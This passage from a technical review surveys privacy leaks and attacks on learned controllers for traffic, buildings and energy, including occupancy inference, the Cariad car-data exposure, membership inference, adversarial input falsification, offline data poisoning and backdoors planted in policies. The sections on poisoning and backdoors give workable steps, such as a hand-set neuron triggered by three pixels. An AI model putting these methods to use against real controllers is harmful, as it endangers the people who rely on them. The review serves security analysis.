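| Add noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.44 | 59.9% |
| DP-SGD, middle setting | 0.34 | 21.4% |

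Pruning and mild rounding save bandwidth but gave almost no privacy. The stronger settings may protect less than these results suggest, because the attacker had trained only on unaltered gradients. An attacker who knew about the rounding or noise could include it in training. In the four-step averaging test, training the attacker on averages cut its error in the action shares from 58 points to 30.

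Salehi and colleagues trained their attacker on simulated updates protected by their own defence, which reduces each weight to one randomized bit. At their strictest setting, the largest possible weight change shifts the odds of the bit only from 50:50 to about 57:43. The attack's accuracy fell from 91% to between 22% and 30%, depending on how the cars generated the random bits. This is still better than the 10% expected from guessing, because an update contains many bits and the attacker can combine the little that each one reveals.

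Bhujel and colleagues did not check whether robots trained with altered gradients could still learn to navigate. A study by He and Anle measured how noise affected both privacy and reward on Hopper. With very little noise, the attack recovered 81% of actions and the controller earned a reward of 95.5. Enough noise to cut recovery to 10% also cut the reward to 35.

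## How much do these leaks threaten people's privacy?

The threat depends first on whether a controller's records describe individuals. An attacker who recovered every input of the Cologne signal would still not know who was driving. Similarly, if a voltage controller reads the total load on a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, its readings combine the consumption of every home on that line.

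Other controllers need data on individual cars, homes or people. A traffic signal that relies on vehicle messages may store each car's trips with an identifier. A charging manager logs when a particular car plugs in and leaves. A home battery controller logs the household's load. This data can reveal appliance use, when people are home and even whether they have a job, according to *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025). The heating controller in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) learns from sensors the occupant wears, although its test used a simplified environment instead of a real building.

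Sensors can also collect more than the controller needs. *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) uses microphones to detect people who sit too still for a motion sensor. A device in the room turns each second of sound into a short list of numbers and sends that list on, but the speaker's identity can still leak.

A count can describe one person if the group is small enough. A single car on a farm lane at five in the morning probably belongs to the farmer. Offices have the same problem because many rooms have only one regular user.

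### What room sensors reveal

In *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2016) reduced 20 days of real movement records for four people in a 15-zone office building to minute-by-minute counts of the people in each zone. They then tried to work out each person's location from the counts, playing the part of an insider who knew each person's office and usual movements. Between 67% and 85% of a person's moves began or ended at their own office, so when the count in a private office rose from zero to one, the attacker could usually tell who had walked in.

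The attacker located people correctly 96.8% of the time. Always guessing "outside the building" would have been right 77% of the time, so using the counts eliminated about 86% of the errors that guess would have made. This is a strong result, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The counts were exact, four people are much easier to tell apart than four hundred, and the attacker learned the movement patterns partly from two days of individual location records.

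Temperature and humidity readings can reveal when somebody comes home, because a person adds heat and moisture to the air. In *Bounding Privacy Leakage in Smart Buildings*, Alisic, Molinari and colleagues (2020) simulated a week in four apartments of a research building at KTH, a university in Stockholm, with readings every nine minutes. The attacker had a model of how the apartment responds to someone entering, tried every possible arrival time and kept the one that best fitted the readings. With clean temperature data, this gave the correct time step for the arrival they examined.

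Alisic and colleagues then added random noise to the readings and repeated the estimate 1,000 times. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C spread the estimates by about 6 minutes, and 1.5 °C spread them by about an hour. Noise obscured the estimates from humidity less, spreading them by only 3 and 7 minutes at the same two noise settings. However, they had fitted the attacker's model partly to the true occupancy of the apartment under attack, which a burglar would not know.

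### Watching the ventilation

The controller's actions can also reveal whether people are present, without any attack on the model. Demand-driven systems save energy by adjusting the airflow in each zone to the people there, as *Using Statistical Models to Detect Occupancy in Buildings* (2022) describes, so anyone who can measure the airflow can use it to infer occupancy. A system that ventilates every room for full occupancy all day does not reveal this information.

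The building model that Jia and colleagues used shows how direct the link can be. Each person gives off 0.1 kW of heat, the cooling air enters at 12.8 °C, and the room may warm to 26 °C. Since it takes 1 kJ to warm a kilogram of air by one degree, a room with $n$ people needs an airflow of

$$\frac{0.1\,n}{1 \times (26 - 12.8)} \approx 0.0076\,n \ \text{kg per second}.$$

An observer who measures an airflow of 0.023 kg per second can infer that three people are in the room. A single person needs less air than the ventilation minimum, so airflow alone would not show whether the room is empty or has one person in it. But the heating coil's output would, because the coil warms the incoming air more when there is no body heat in the room. In a real room, sunshine and computers would make these signals less clear.

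Jia and colleagues' controller calculates the cheapest airflow from a model of the building. A learned controller with a similar strategy would leak information in a similar way. If it had also learned to prepare rooms in advance, its actions might reveal the occupants' routine even on days they stayed away. The 96.8% accuracy does not apply to an attacker who only watches the vents, because the attacker who achieved it had the counts themselves.

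Feng and Nekouei (2024), in *Privacy-aware Fully Model-Free Event-triggered Cloud-based HVAC Control*, study a learned controller that runs on a cloud provider's computers and sets the airflow in a simulated building from temperature and carbon dioxide readings. Earlier work they cite estimated occupancy from carbon dioxide with over 90% accuracy, so the provider could learn when people are in the building. To prevent this, they encrypt the readings and commands in a form that the provider can calculate with but not read.

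Encryption does not hide when messages arrive. To save computing, Feng and Nekouei's system uses a second neural network to select when readings are worth sending. If people coming and going trigger more messages, the provider could still infer roughly when the building is in use.

### When the log itself leaks

An attacker who gets hold of the raw log does not need to infer anything. In December 2024, news broke that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left movement data from about 800,000 electric cars poorly protected in cloud storage. According to heise's *Stored in the cloud*, a whistleblower found the data and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the company, which closed the gap.

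*Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a talk on the leak by Flüpke and Kreil, gives more exact figures. The data covered 807,357 cars and contained 893 million positions, or about 1,100 per car. For 468,721 cars, the coordinates had six decimal places, which corresponds to about 10 cm. For the other 338,636, they had one decimal place, or about 10 km. Satellite navigation in a car is usually less accurate than the 10 cm precision with which the database stored positions, but it was still easily accurate enough to identify a driveway.

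The leak also included more than 600,000 user entries with names and email addresses, some with a home address or mobile number. TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info* reports that the app collected the car's location every time the driver switched the car off. Flüpke and Kreil could see where a person lived, worked, shopped and took their children to school. They could also see who had parked at a brothel or worked for an intelligence service.

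Cariad told reporters that it had never combined the data to create movement profiles, and that it had found no sign that anyone except the Chaos Computer Club had accessed the data, though its analysis was unfinished. It said it had collected the data to improve batteries and their software. A learned charging controller would need much the same records, such as battery levels and plug-in times.

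A small policy can hold far less information than this. The leaked status messages came to 9.5 terabytes, while the Cologne network takes up about 23 kilobytes. If the network stored only positions, at 24 bytes for each latitude, longitude and time, it would have room for about 960, fewer than the leak contained for an average car. Compression would make room for more, and networks that process camera images are far larger, so size alone does not guarantee privacy. But for most controllers, a thief would learn much more about people from the log than from the weights.

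### The case that attacks on models are overrated

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that regulators and researchers overestimate what outsiders can learn from a trained model. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiments, and covers membership inference, property inference and reconstruction.

Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of Alice, who uses membership inference to find out whether her neighbour Neil's data helped to train a model. Her attack shows that a record matching what she knows about Neil was in the training data. If the data cover only a sample of the population, the record may belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was included. She could still learn his income, but only if all the records that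 match him show similar incomes.

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a general fact about the training data, such as whether a set of images contains noise. Domingo-Ferrer points out that such facts rarely reveal anything about a particular person.

Reconstruction from a finished model is harder still, because the attacker has to guess possible records and test each one for membership. Domingo-Ferrer compares this to guessing a cryptographic key, which is infeasible by brute force at 64 bits or more. If a home's hourly load can take 100 values, one day has $100^{24}$ possible records, or about 159 bits. Real consumption is more predictable, so a clever attacker would need fewer guesses. But a plausible result might be wrong, and an attacker without the original data has no sure way to check. Attacks such as TRACE avoid this guessing only because they use the gradients from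 training.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, tested part of this argument against the literature. They reviewed 13 membership attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set four conditions for a realistic threat:

- The model is not badly overfitted, with accuracy on its training data at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
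- The model is good enough to use, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the attack's positive results are right when 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack needs few extra models and queries.

No attack met all four conditions, and only 16 of the 61 combinations met the third. In one case, the share of positive results that were correct fell from 98.7% to 89.0% when members made up a tenth of the candidates instead of half.

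The case against these attacks is slightly weaker than the result suggests. For 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers gave too little information to judge overfitting, so those attacks failed for lack of evidence. The condition on computing effort is also a poor fit for small controllers. Jebreel and colleagues class an attack as computationally demanding if it needs two or more extra models, but anyone with a decent simulator could train dozens of networks the size of the Cologne one.

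### What repeated records and side information add

Neil's deniability depends on Alice knowing only a few common facts about him. A household's load record contains hundreds of readings in sequence, and another household is very unlikely to have the same ones, so it is hard to attribute a positive test to a similar household. Jebreel and colleagues would object that it is contrived to assume an attacker knows this much. An attacker who has the whole record also often has little left to learn, unless membership itself is sensitive, as in a heating trial for low-income households.

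A household also contributes many records, and weak evidence from each can add up. For example, if one in 100 candidate households took part and each record multiplies the odds of membership by 1.1, then 100 independent records multiply the odds by about 13,800 and raise the probability of membership from 1% to 99%. If the records are so similar that they provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the odds rise by a factor of 6.7 and the probability is 6%.

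Johansson and colleagues tested these attacks on forecasting models, using brain-wave recordings and electricity data from Portugal. Each electricity model was trained on data from 20 customers and used 100 hours of consumption to predict the next 20 hours. The attacker could query the model, knew how it had been trained, had all of the target customer's records and trained 64 shadow models. When the attacker multiplied the scores of one person's or customer's records, detection was often perfect. The attacks were less effective on electricity data than on brain waves, probably because many customers have similar daily routines.

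This is good evidence that testing records one at a time can understate the risk, but it does not show that a typical home is easy to detect:

- Johansson and colleagues call the customers households, but they excluded any with an average load below about 50 kilowatts. That is more than a hundred times the load of a typical home, so these were probably businesses or large buildings.
- Each customer supplied 14,881 records, but neighbouring ones shared 119 of their 120 hours. The data contained only 125 separate stretches per customer.
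- Twenty customers is a small training set, and the attacks worked better with smaller ones.
- An attacker can compare a forecast with what actually happened, but not a control action.

Domingo-Ferrer concedes an exception for property inference that matters a lot for energy. In federated training, all of a participant's data may concern one person, so a general fact about the data is also a fact about that person. Domingo-Ferrer's example is a phone that holds its owner's health measurements. A home battery controller is similar, as is a private car, the case in Salehi and colleagues' attack on starting roads. The same reasoning seems to apply to any policy trained for a single home, because what it learns about occupancy concerns the people who live there.

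Side information also makes it easier to identify people in anonymous data. The room counts in Jia and colleagues' study contained no names, but an office directory supplied the names.

### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which clearly includes a log of somebody's trips. The main guidance on networks trained on such logs comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so national authorities should decide case by case whether it is.

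A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and any side information. A public model may therefore need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach.

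The owner has to document the evidence, such as the results of membership and reconstruction attacks and the ratio of training data to parameters. If the documents do not show that the protections work, the authority can find that the owner has failed in its duty of accountability.

Domingo-Ferrer criticizes EU rules for implicitly treating releasing a model as comparable to releasing its data. The EDPB's approach is more flexible, but it requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the training data. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that some records can remain vulnerable even when a model is not overfitted. A low average success rate for attacks would therefore not be enough to show that a model is anonymous.

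The opinion covers models trained on personal data, so it does not apply to a signal controller trained only on synthetic cars. A policy trained on thousands of homes could plausibly qualify as anonymous after thorough testing. A policy trained on one known home would be harder to defend as anonymous, because its behaviour may show when the residents are usually in, even if nobody can recover a single record. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that an anonymous model processes in use.

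### Ranking the routes

The table ranks the ways of obtaining personal information by how strong the evidence is that they work on real people's data, and shows how much effort each one takes.

| Route | Best evidence | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying the raw logs | A real exposure of 807,357 cars, described by Flüpke and Kreil | Low if the owner has left storage badly protected; no knowledge of the model |
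| 2. Reading building sensors | Real movements of four people, in Jia and colleagues' study; simulated apartments, in Alisic and colleagues' | Access to the building system, plus a directory or a model of the rooms |
| 3. Watching control actions | The physics of demand-driven ventilation | Low for anyone who can measure airflow or see commands |
| 4. Testing a finished model for membership | Real electricity data for forecasting models, in Johansson and colleagues' study; simulated robots for controllers | Query access, the target's records, similar data and shadow models |
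| 5. Reading updates during federated training | Simulated cars and robots | Control of the server or access to unprotected updates, plus example data |
| 6. Reconstructing records from a finished policy | Small simulated floor plans, but no personal records | Very high |

The ranking would change if a manufacturer deleted its logs after training and sold the policy in every thermostat, because attackers would have no central archive to steal, but any buyer could query the policy as often as they liked.

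## How do false inputs and tampered training make a controller misbehave?

Someone who has stolen a controller's weights, or trained a surrogate, can also use the copy to plan sabotage. In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies the controller's inputs so that it chooses a worse action. All the harm comes through the controller's decisions, because the attacker doesn't directly change the policy or the true state of the system. An attacker who can reach the training process can instead make the controller learn the wrong behaviour.

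### Finding the worst small change

Let $o$ be the true observation and $\delta$ the attacker's change to it, so that the controller receives $o+\delta$. The attacker chooses a measure of harm $H$, such as how unlikely the controller becomes to take its usual action, and looks for

$$\max_{\delta} H(o+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every input } i.$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single input may change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the problem can become trivial without such a limit, because an attacker who can replace every reading can show the controller any situation. A realistic budget might be the size of normal sensor error.

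An attacker who knows the weights can search for the worst change by projected gradient ascent. The gradient shows, for each input, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the harm. The attacker moves every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} H\big(o+\delta^{(k)}\big)\Big).$$

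In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search on image classifiers from many random starting points. The runs found different changes that did similar harm, so a more harmful change is probably hard to find with gradients alone. The fast gradient sign method is a version of this search that uses less computation because it takes only one step, of size $\varepsilon$.

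A controller with three inputs and two actions is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose that it takes action A whenever the score difference

$$D = 0.5\,o_1 - 0.3\,o_2 + 0.2\,o_3 + b$$

is positive, and action B otherwise. At the moment, $D = 0.12$. The attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.13 and raises the second by 0.13, which changes $D$ by

$$-0.13 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = -0.13.$$

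The difference falls to −0.01 and the controller switches to B. Any budget above 0.12 would have caused the switch. Random errors of the same size are far less dangerous. If each input changes by a random amount between −0.13 and 0.13, the controller switches to B only about once in 3,200 tries.

An attacker can more easily change the action chosen by a network that takes images, because thousands of tiny changes add up. A typical Atari controller receives four frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even if each number had a weight of 0.01, a change of 0.0005 to every pixel would move the score difference between two actions by 0.14.

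### One wrong action and many

The harm from a flipped action depends on when it happens. In the video game Pong, the paddle's direction makes no difference while the ball is at the far end of the screen, but one wrong move when the ball is about to arrive loses the point.

The value functions give the exact cost. If the controller takes a wrong action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and the attack then stops, the expected loss is $V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. For a longer attack, the total loss is

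$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\right],$$

averaged over runs under attack. The losses add up, and each wrong action can also lead to a state where the next one costs more. In Cart-Pole, a single push the wrong way tilts the pole a little and the controller corrects it. About ten pushes in the same direction are enough to end the run.

The most harmful sequence therefore requires planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues show that the value of a fixed policy under the strongest attack, $\tilde V$, satisfies

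$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[r + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of false states that the attacker may show in place of $s$. The policy responds to the false state $\tilde s$, but the system moves on from the true one. This is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are false observations and the attacker's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses this fact to train a DQN against a frozen controller.

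Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage, proportional to the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed falsification can cause. The limit is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies this shift by 19,802 times the largest reward for one step, while the worst conceivable loss is only 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore useful only if no allowed falsification can shift the probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

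Researchers mostly measure robustness by running attacks, and a weak attack makes a controller look safer than it is. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 2,328 attackers for each training method and simulated robot, and notes that earlier studies used as few as 30.

### What the first attacks showed

In 2017, several groups tested observation attacks on Atari games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the fast gradient sign method to attack policies playing four games. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were more vulnerable than policies trained with two other methods.

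A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store, so no camera or screen could deliver it. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software, just before they reach the network. Someone with that access could feed in a different picture or overwrite the network's chosen action.

Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total amount of change in a few pixels. For an input of this size, that total is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the best such change added a fake ball below the real one. These attacks did the most damage, and they are closer to something a person could do to a real scene.

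*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared crafted input changes with random noise in Pong. Crafted changes of 0.001 were enough for a successful attack. Random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, but noise of up to 0.05 also severely damaged play. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed therefore doesn't need to know anything about the network.

Timing made a large difference. Kos and Song altered frames only when the controller's own value estimate was high, which usually meant that it was close to scoring. This took about 120 altered frames per game and worked much better than altering every tenth frame, which took about 125. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in five games, attacking a quarter of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. The attacker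 acted only when the controller strongly preferred its best action to its worst, a sign that the choice mattered.

Lin and colleagues also steered controllers towards chosen states. The attacker used a second network to predict the future frames that 2,000 possible action sequences would produce, and picked a sequence that ended near the target. The attacker then falsified the current frame to make the controller take the first action in that sequence, and planned again from the resulting state. This attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, which had many randomly moving enemies and where the predictions were less accurate. The targets were all states that random play could reach, so the experiment shows that an attacker can steer where the controller ends up, but not that a disastrous state is always reachable.

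### Attacks planned on a surrogate

As in Behzadan and Hsu's Cart-Pole tests, an attacker without the weights can plan the change on a surrogate. It carries over to the original if the two networks respond to their inputs in similar ways, even if their weights differ. In the three-input example, a surrogate with weights (0.4, −0.4, 0.1) gives exactly the same attack, because only the signs matter. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the third weight, the attack moves the original's score difference by only

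$$-0.13 \times (0.5 + 0.3 - 0.2) = -0.078,$$

and the controller still takes action A. The attacker would now need a budget above 0.20 instead of 0.12. A larger budget can therefore make up for a poorer copy.

Huang and colleagues also found that attacks worked best when computed from the target's own weights, less well from a policy trained with the same algorithm, and worst from one trained with a different algorithm. Even the attacks from a different algorithm significantly lowered the score in most games, especially when allowed to change the input more. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot worked almost as well across algorithms.

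Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, report that more than 70% of the input changes crafted for one Pong network also affected a second one. But they had given the second network a similar architecture and trained it on the first one's replay buffer, which made it a closer copy than an outsider would usually have.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes an attacker who has only 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour, about 6,000 steps, and a similar environment to practise in. The attacker uses these to train a surrogate policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and a score for how far that observation departs from the safe recordings. The attacker then finds the false input by gradient ascent through all three. In 12 of 15 test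 conditions, the attack caused more safety violations than other attacks with the same access, such as random falsification. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the target's own critics.

Planning the attack needs little access, but carrying it out needs a lot. At every step, the attacker has to read the true observation, calculate the change and deliver it before the controller acts. In these tests, the attacker could alter every input.

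### Observations, actions, rewards and messages

An attacker who can tamper with actions does not need to fool the network. If the controller orders a push to the left, the attacker sends the motor an order to push right.

Rewards matter only during training, because a finished policy no longer uses them. Even then, an attacker could make some changes to the reward function, such as adding a potential-shaping term, without altering the best policy.

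Controllers that coordinate with each other also exchange messages. A message is an input to the controller that receives it, so sending a false one is a kind of observation attack. An attacker may be able to change a message much more than a sensor reading without being detected. A temperature reading that jumps by 20 degrees suggests a broken sensor, but messages from a neighbouring controller may legitimately vary a lot from one minute to the next.

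| Target of tampering | Access needed | Simpler ways to do harm with that access |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A sensor, its surroundings or its data link | Block the sensor or send large random errors, if nobody checks the readings |
| Actions | The link between the controller and the machine | None needed, since the attacker already commands the machine |
| Rewards | The training computer or its stored records | Rewrite the reward function, or replace the finished policy |
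| Messages | A neighbouring controller or the network between them | Misuse the neighbour's own machine, or cut the connection |

Attackers usually have a reason to choose the harder method only if they want to stay hidden.

### Poisoned records

Poisoning means corrupting the data a controller learns from. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes it as more realistic than tampering with a model's weights, because the attacker only has to influence the data stream. Behzadan and Munir tried it on a DQN that was still learning Pong. They trained a second network to lose, then altered the frames the DQN saw so that the losing moves looked best. The DQN's score soon fell below that of a DQN trained without interference and stayed there. The attacker had to follow the training live and alter each new frame before the DQN received it.

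Offline reinforcement learning makes this easier, because the attacker can alter the archive at leisure before training begins. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume a malicious data provider who contributes to a shared dataset. The attack removes rare behaviour from the records:

1. Sort all pairs of observation and action into a few groups of similar pairs. For one walking robot, eight groups worked best.
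2. Describe each stretch of five steps by its sequence of groups, leaving out repeats. For example, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 becomes 3, 7.
3. Find the stretches with the rarest patterns.
4. Change their numbers slightly, so that they match the most common pattern within reach.

Rare patterns matter because a good policy may need them more often than they appear in the data. If the good policy takes each action in a five-step sequence twice as often as the policy that produced the data, it will follow the whole sequence up to $2^5 = 32$ times as often. Zhou and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the error in the policy's value estimates can grow by the same factor.

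In tests on three simulated robots with four training algorithms, altering 1% of the training data by at most 5% cut the controllers' reward by an average of 86% to 89%, depending on the robot. When the attacker grouped the records using features from a trained network, the average loss was 88% to 93%. An attacker who could access only a random 1% of one dataset still cut the reward by 70%.

Zhou and colleagues measure the 5% limit against the largest number in each observation, so smaller numbers can change by much more than 5%. If the largest number is a joint speed of 10 radians per second, the attacker may shift every entry by up to 0.5, including a joint angle that is normally 0.1.

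Even so, the size of the effect is hard to explain. Behaviour cloning, one of the four algorithms, imitates the records it is trained on. It should hardly change when 99% of them are intact, yet it lost as much reward as the others. The proof does not explain this, because it concerns value estimates, which behaviour cloning does not use. The proof also sets only an upper limit on errors, which does not show that they occur. These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on the figures.

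The records are just numbers in a file, so this attack requires nothing physical. A contributor who controls 1% of an archive has few simpler ways to damage the finished controller. But a controller that has lost nearly 90% of its reward would fail any reasonable test before use, so the likely damage is a wasted training run.

### Backdoors

A backdoored controller passes such a test because it behaves normally until a trigger appears, when it takes an action the attacker has chosen.

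According to *Angel or Demon* (2026), attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with both observations and rewards. The attacker adds the trigger to a few observations during training and raises the reward whenever the controller responds with the target action. Through ordinary training, the network then learns that this action earns a high reward when the trigger is present. An attacker who can edit stored records can get the same result without being present during training. The attack in *CS-GBA* (2026), which targets offline training, adds a trigger and a high reward to 5% of the records.

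Some attackers need less access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that whoever supplies the simulator can plant a backdoor without changing the rewards. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies a ready-made policy that trains alongside the victim in a shared environment. This policy can influence the victim only through its own actions, and a particular sequence of those actions later triggers the backdoor.

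### Backdoors in a software component

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks on the supply chain, the outside code and models that developers build on. One of them, TrojanentRL, targets the rollout buffer, the component that stores each batch of steps for training. Developers usually download this code and seldom read it. The malicious version checks each image for a white mark in the corner and alters observations and rewards so that the network learns the response the attacker chose.

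The attacker needs to get altered code into a library that the owner uses, but does not need access to the owner's computers. Retraining does not help as long as the owner keeps the same library, because the new network learns the backdoor again. A clean copy of the library would solve the problem.

InfrectroRL, the second attack, edits the weights of a finished policy. It needs no training data and only minutes of computing. The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer, disconnects it from every input outside the trigger area and sets the rest so that only the trigger activates it. With three trigger pixels, the neuron's output might be

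$$q = \max(0,\; 2s_1 + 2s_2 - 2s_3 - 3.9).$$

The trigger $(1, 1, 0)$, two white pixels and a black one, produces a signal of 0.1, and almost any other input produces zero. The attacker then chooses one neuron in each later layer to amplify the signal. If each neuron multiplies it by ten, the signal reaches 100 after three layers and overrides the normal choice of action.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. The table shows how much of its normal score the backdoored policy kept without the trigger, how much it lost when the trigger appeared, and how often it then took the target action.

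| Game | TrojanentRL: kept / lost / target action | InfrectroRL: kept / lost / target action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% / 99% |
| Breakout | 98% / 41% / 30% | 100% / 99% / 100% |
| Qbert | 90% / 71% / 31% | 85% / 100% / 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98% / 78% / 23% | 100% / 73% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% / 99% / 97% | 87% / 98% / 100% |
| Beam Rider | 91% / 92% / 100% | 94% / 76% / 100% |

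InfrectroRL gave the attacker almost complete control over the action, while TrojanentRL often disrupted play without controlling it. In Breakout, the TrojanentRL policy took the target action 30% of the time, which is hardly better than chance because the game has only four actions. In Seaquest, the policy also lost a quarter of its normal score, which a careful owner might notice.

To use InfrectroRL, an attacker has to replace the weight file before the owner installs it, for example by uploading the altered policy to a public site under a similar name. With that access, the attacker could also supply a policy that fails at once or performs badly all the time. The backdoor is worth the extra work only if the attacker wants to pass the owner's tests and choose when the policy fails.

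Someone who can slip code into a library has even less need for a backdoor in the policy, because they could copy the training data, steal the policy or replace it. As evidence that such attacks are feasible, Vyas and colleagues cite a malicious package that posed as a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and a 2024 flaw that let attackers run their own commands on other people's computers.

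### Getting the trigger in front of a sensor

Both attacks also require the attacker to show the controller the trigger later. In an Atari test, the researchers write it directly into the image, but a real camera adds noise, blur and changes of light. In the three-pixel example, the neuron does not activate if the pixels differ from the trigger by a total of 0.05, so the trigger is hard to deliver through a camera. A looser setting would work more often, but it would also be easier to set off by accident.

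In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested printed floor patches as backdoor triggers on a small wheeled robot that steered by a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker could place a patch but could not alter the laser readings. Three earlier backdoor attacks made a PPO-trained robot perform the target action in only 21% to 57% of trials. The researchers then trained a policy on many variations of the patch, with different sizes, angles and lighting, and inserted them at the 5% of training steps that mattered most. This raised the success rate to 83.5%. Without the patch, the robot still reached its goal in 89% of trials, compared with 91% for a clean policy.

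This shows that a trigger can work outside a simulator. But the method also adds a term to the training objective that pushes the policy towards the target action, so the attacker seems to need control of the training code and not just of some data. Anyone who can lay a patch on the floor could also block the robot's path with a box, but the patch, unlike a box, can make the robot drive into an obstacle that its laser has already detected.

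## How badly can an attack disrupt road traffic?

### Where learned controllers run today

Learned controllers already operate on public roads, although the best-documented ones set speed limits instead of controlling traffic signals. Since March 2024, neural networks have chosen the limits on electronic signs along Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers on 17 miles of road, all with the same policy. Every 30 seconds, each one picks a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour, based on traffic readings from two roadside radars and the limit chosen for the next sign ahead. The system made about 35 million decisions in its first six months. Preliminary figures show a 26% lower crash rate than a year earlier, but this comparison can't separate the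 controllers' effect from other changes.

The US manual on traffic signs allows the speed limit to fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, so a filter removes any choice by this network that would break the rule. Other safety checks override the network at least 2% of the time. The 10 mph rule would also soften the effect of a false reading. If one sign wrongly showed 30, the three signs before it could show at most 60, 50 and 40, so drivers would slow down gradually, but the slowdown would extend about a mile and a half further. The system can't rely on secrecy, because Zhang and colleagues have published the control algorithm along with recorded inputs and outputs.

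China uses AI signal control at many junctions, but it is hard to tell how much of it is deep reinforcement learning. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district that generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and can extend a green light by up to 15 seconds. Beijing Daily's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports on another system at 62 junctions in Chaoyang, where average delays at the main junctions have fallen by at least 15%. Neither article mentions reinforcement learning. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠“科”）* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot. People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026) reports that AI helps ease congestion at more than 1,200 junctions in Shanghai.

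Li and colleagues built their control chain at a real junction as a trial. Alsaqabi's controller for Kuwait and the controller for the Cologne junction have run only in simulation, as have the attacks on learned controllers described below.

### One false queue in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues assume that the Cologne controller gets its queue data from vehicles' radio messages. The attacker controls a single car or roadside transmitter on the northern approach. The device has valid credentials, so digital signatures do not stop its false messages. The attacker knows about the queues on that approach and the current signal phase, but nothing about the other approaches or the neural network's weights.

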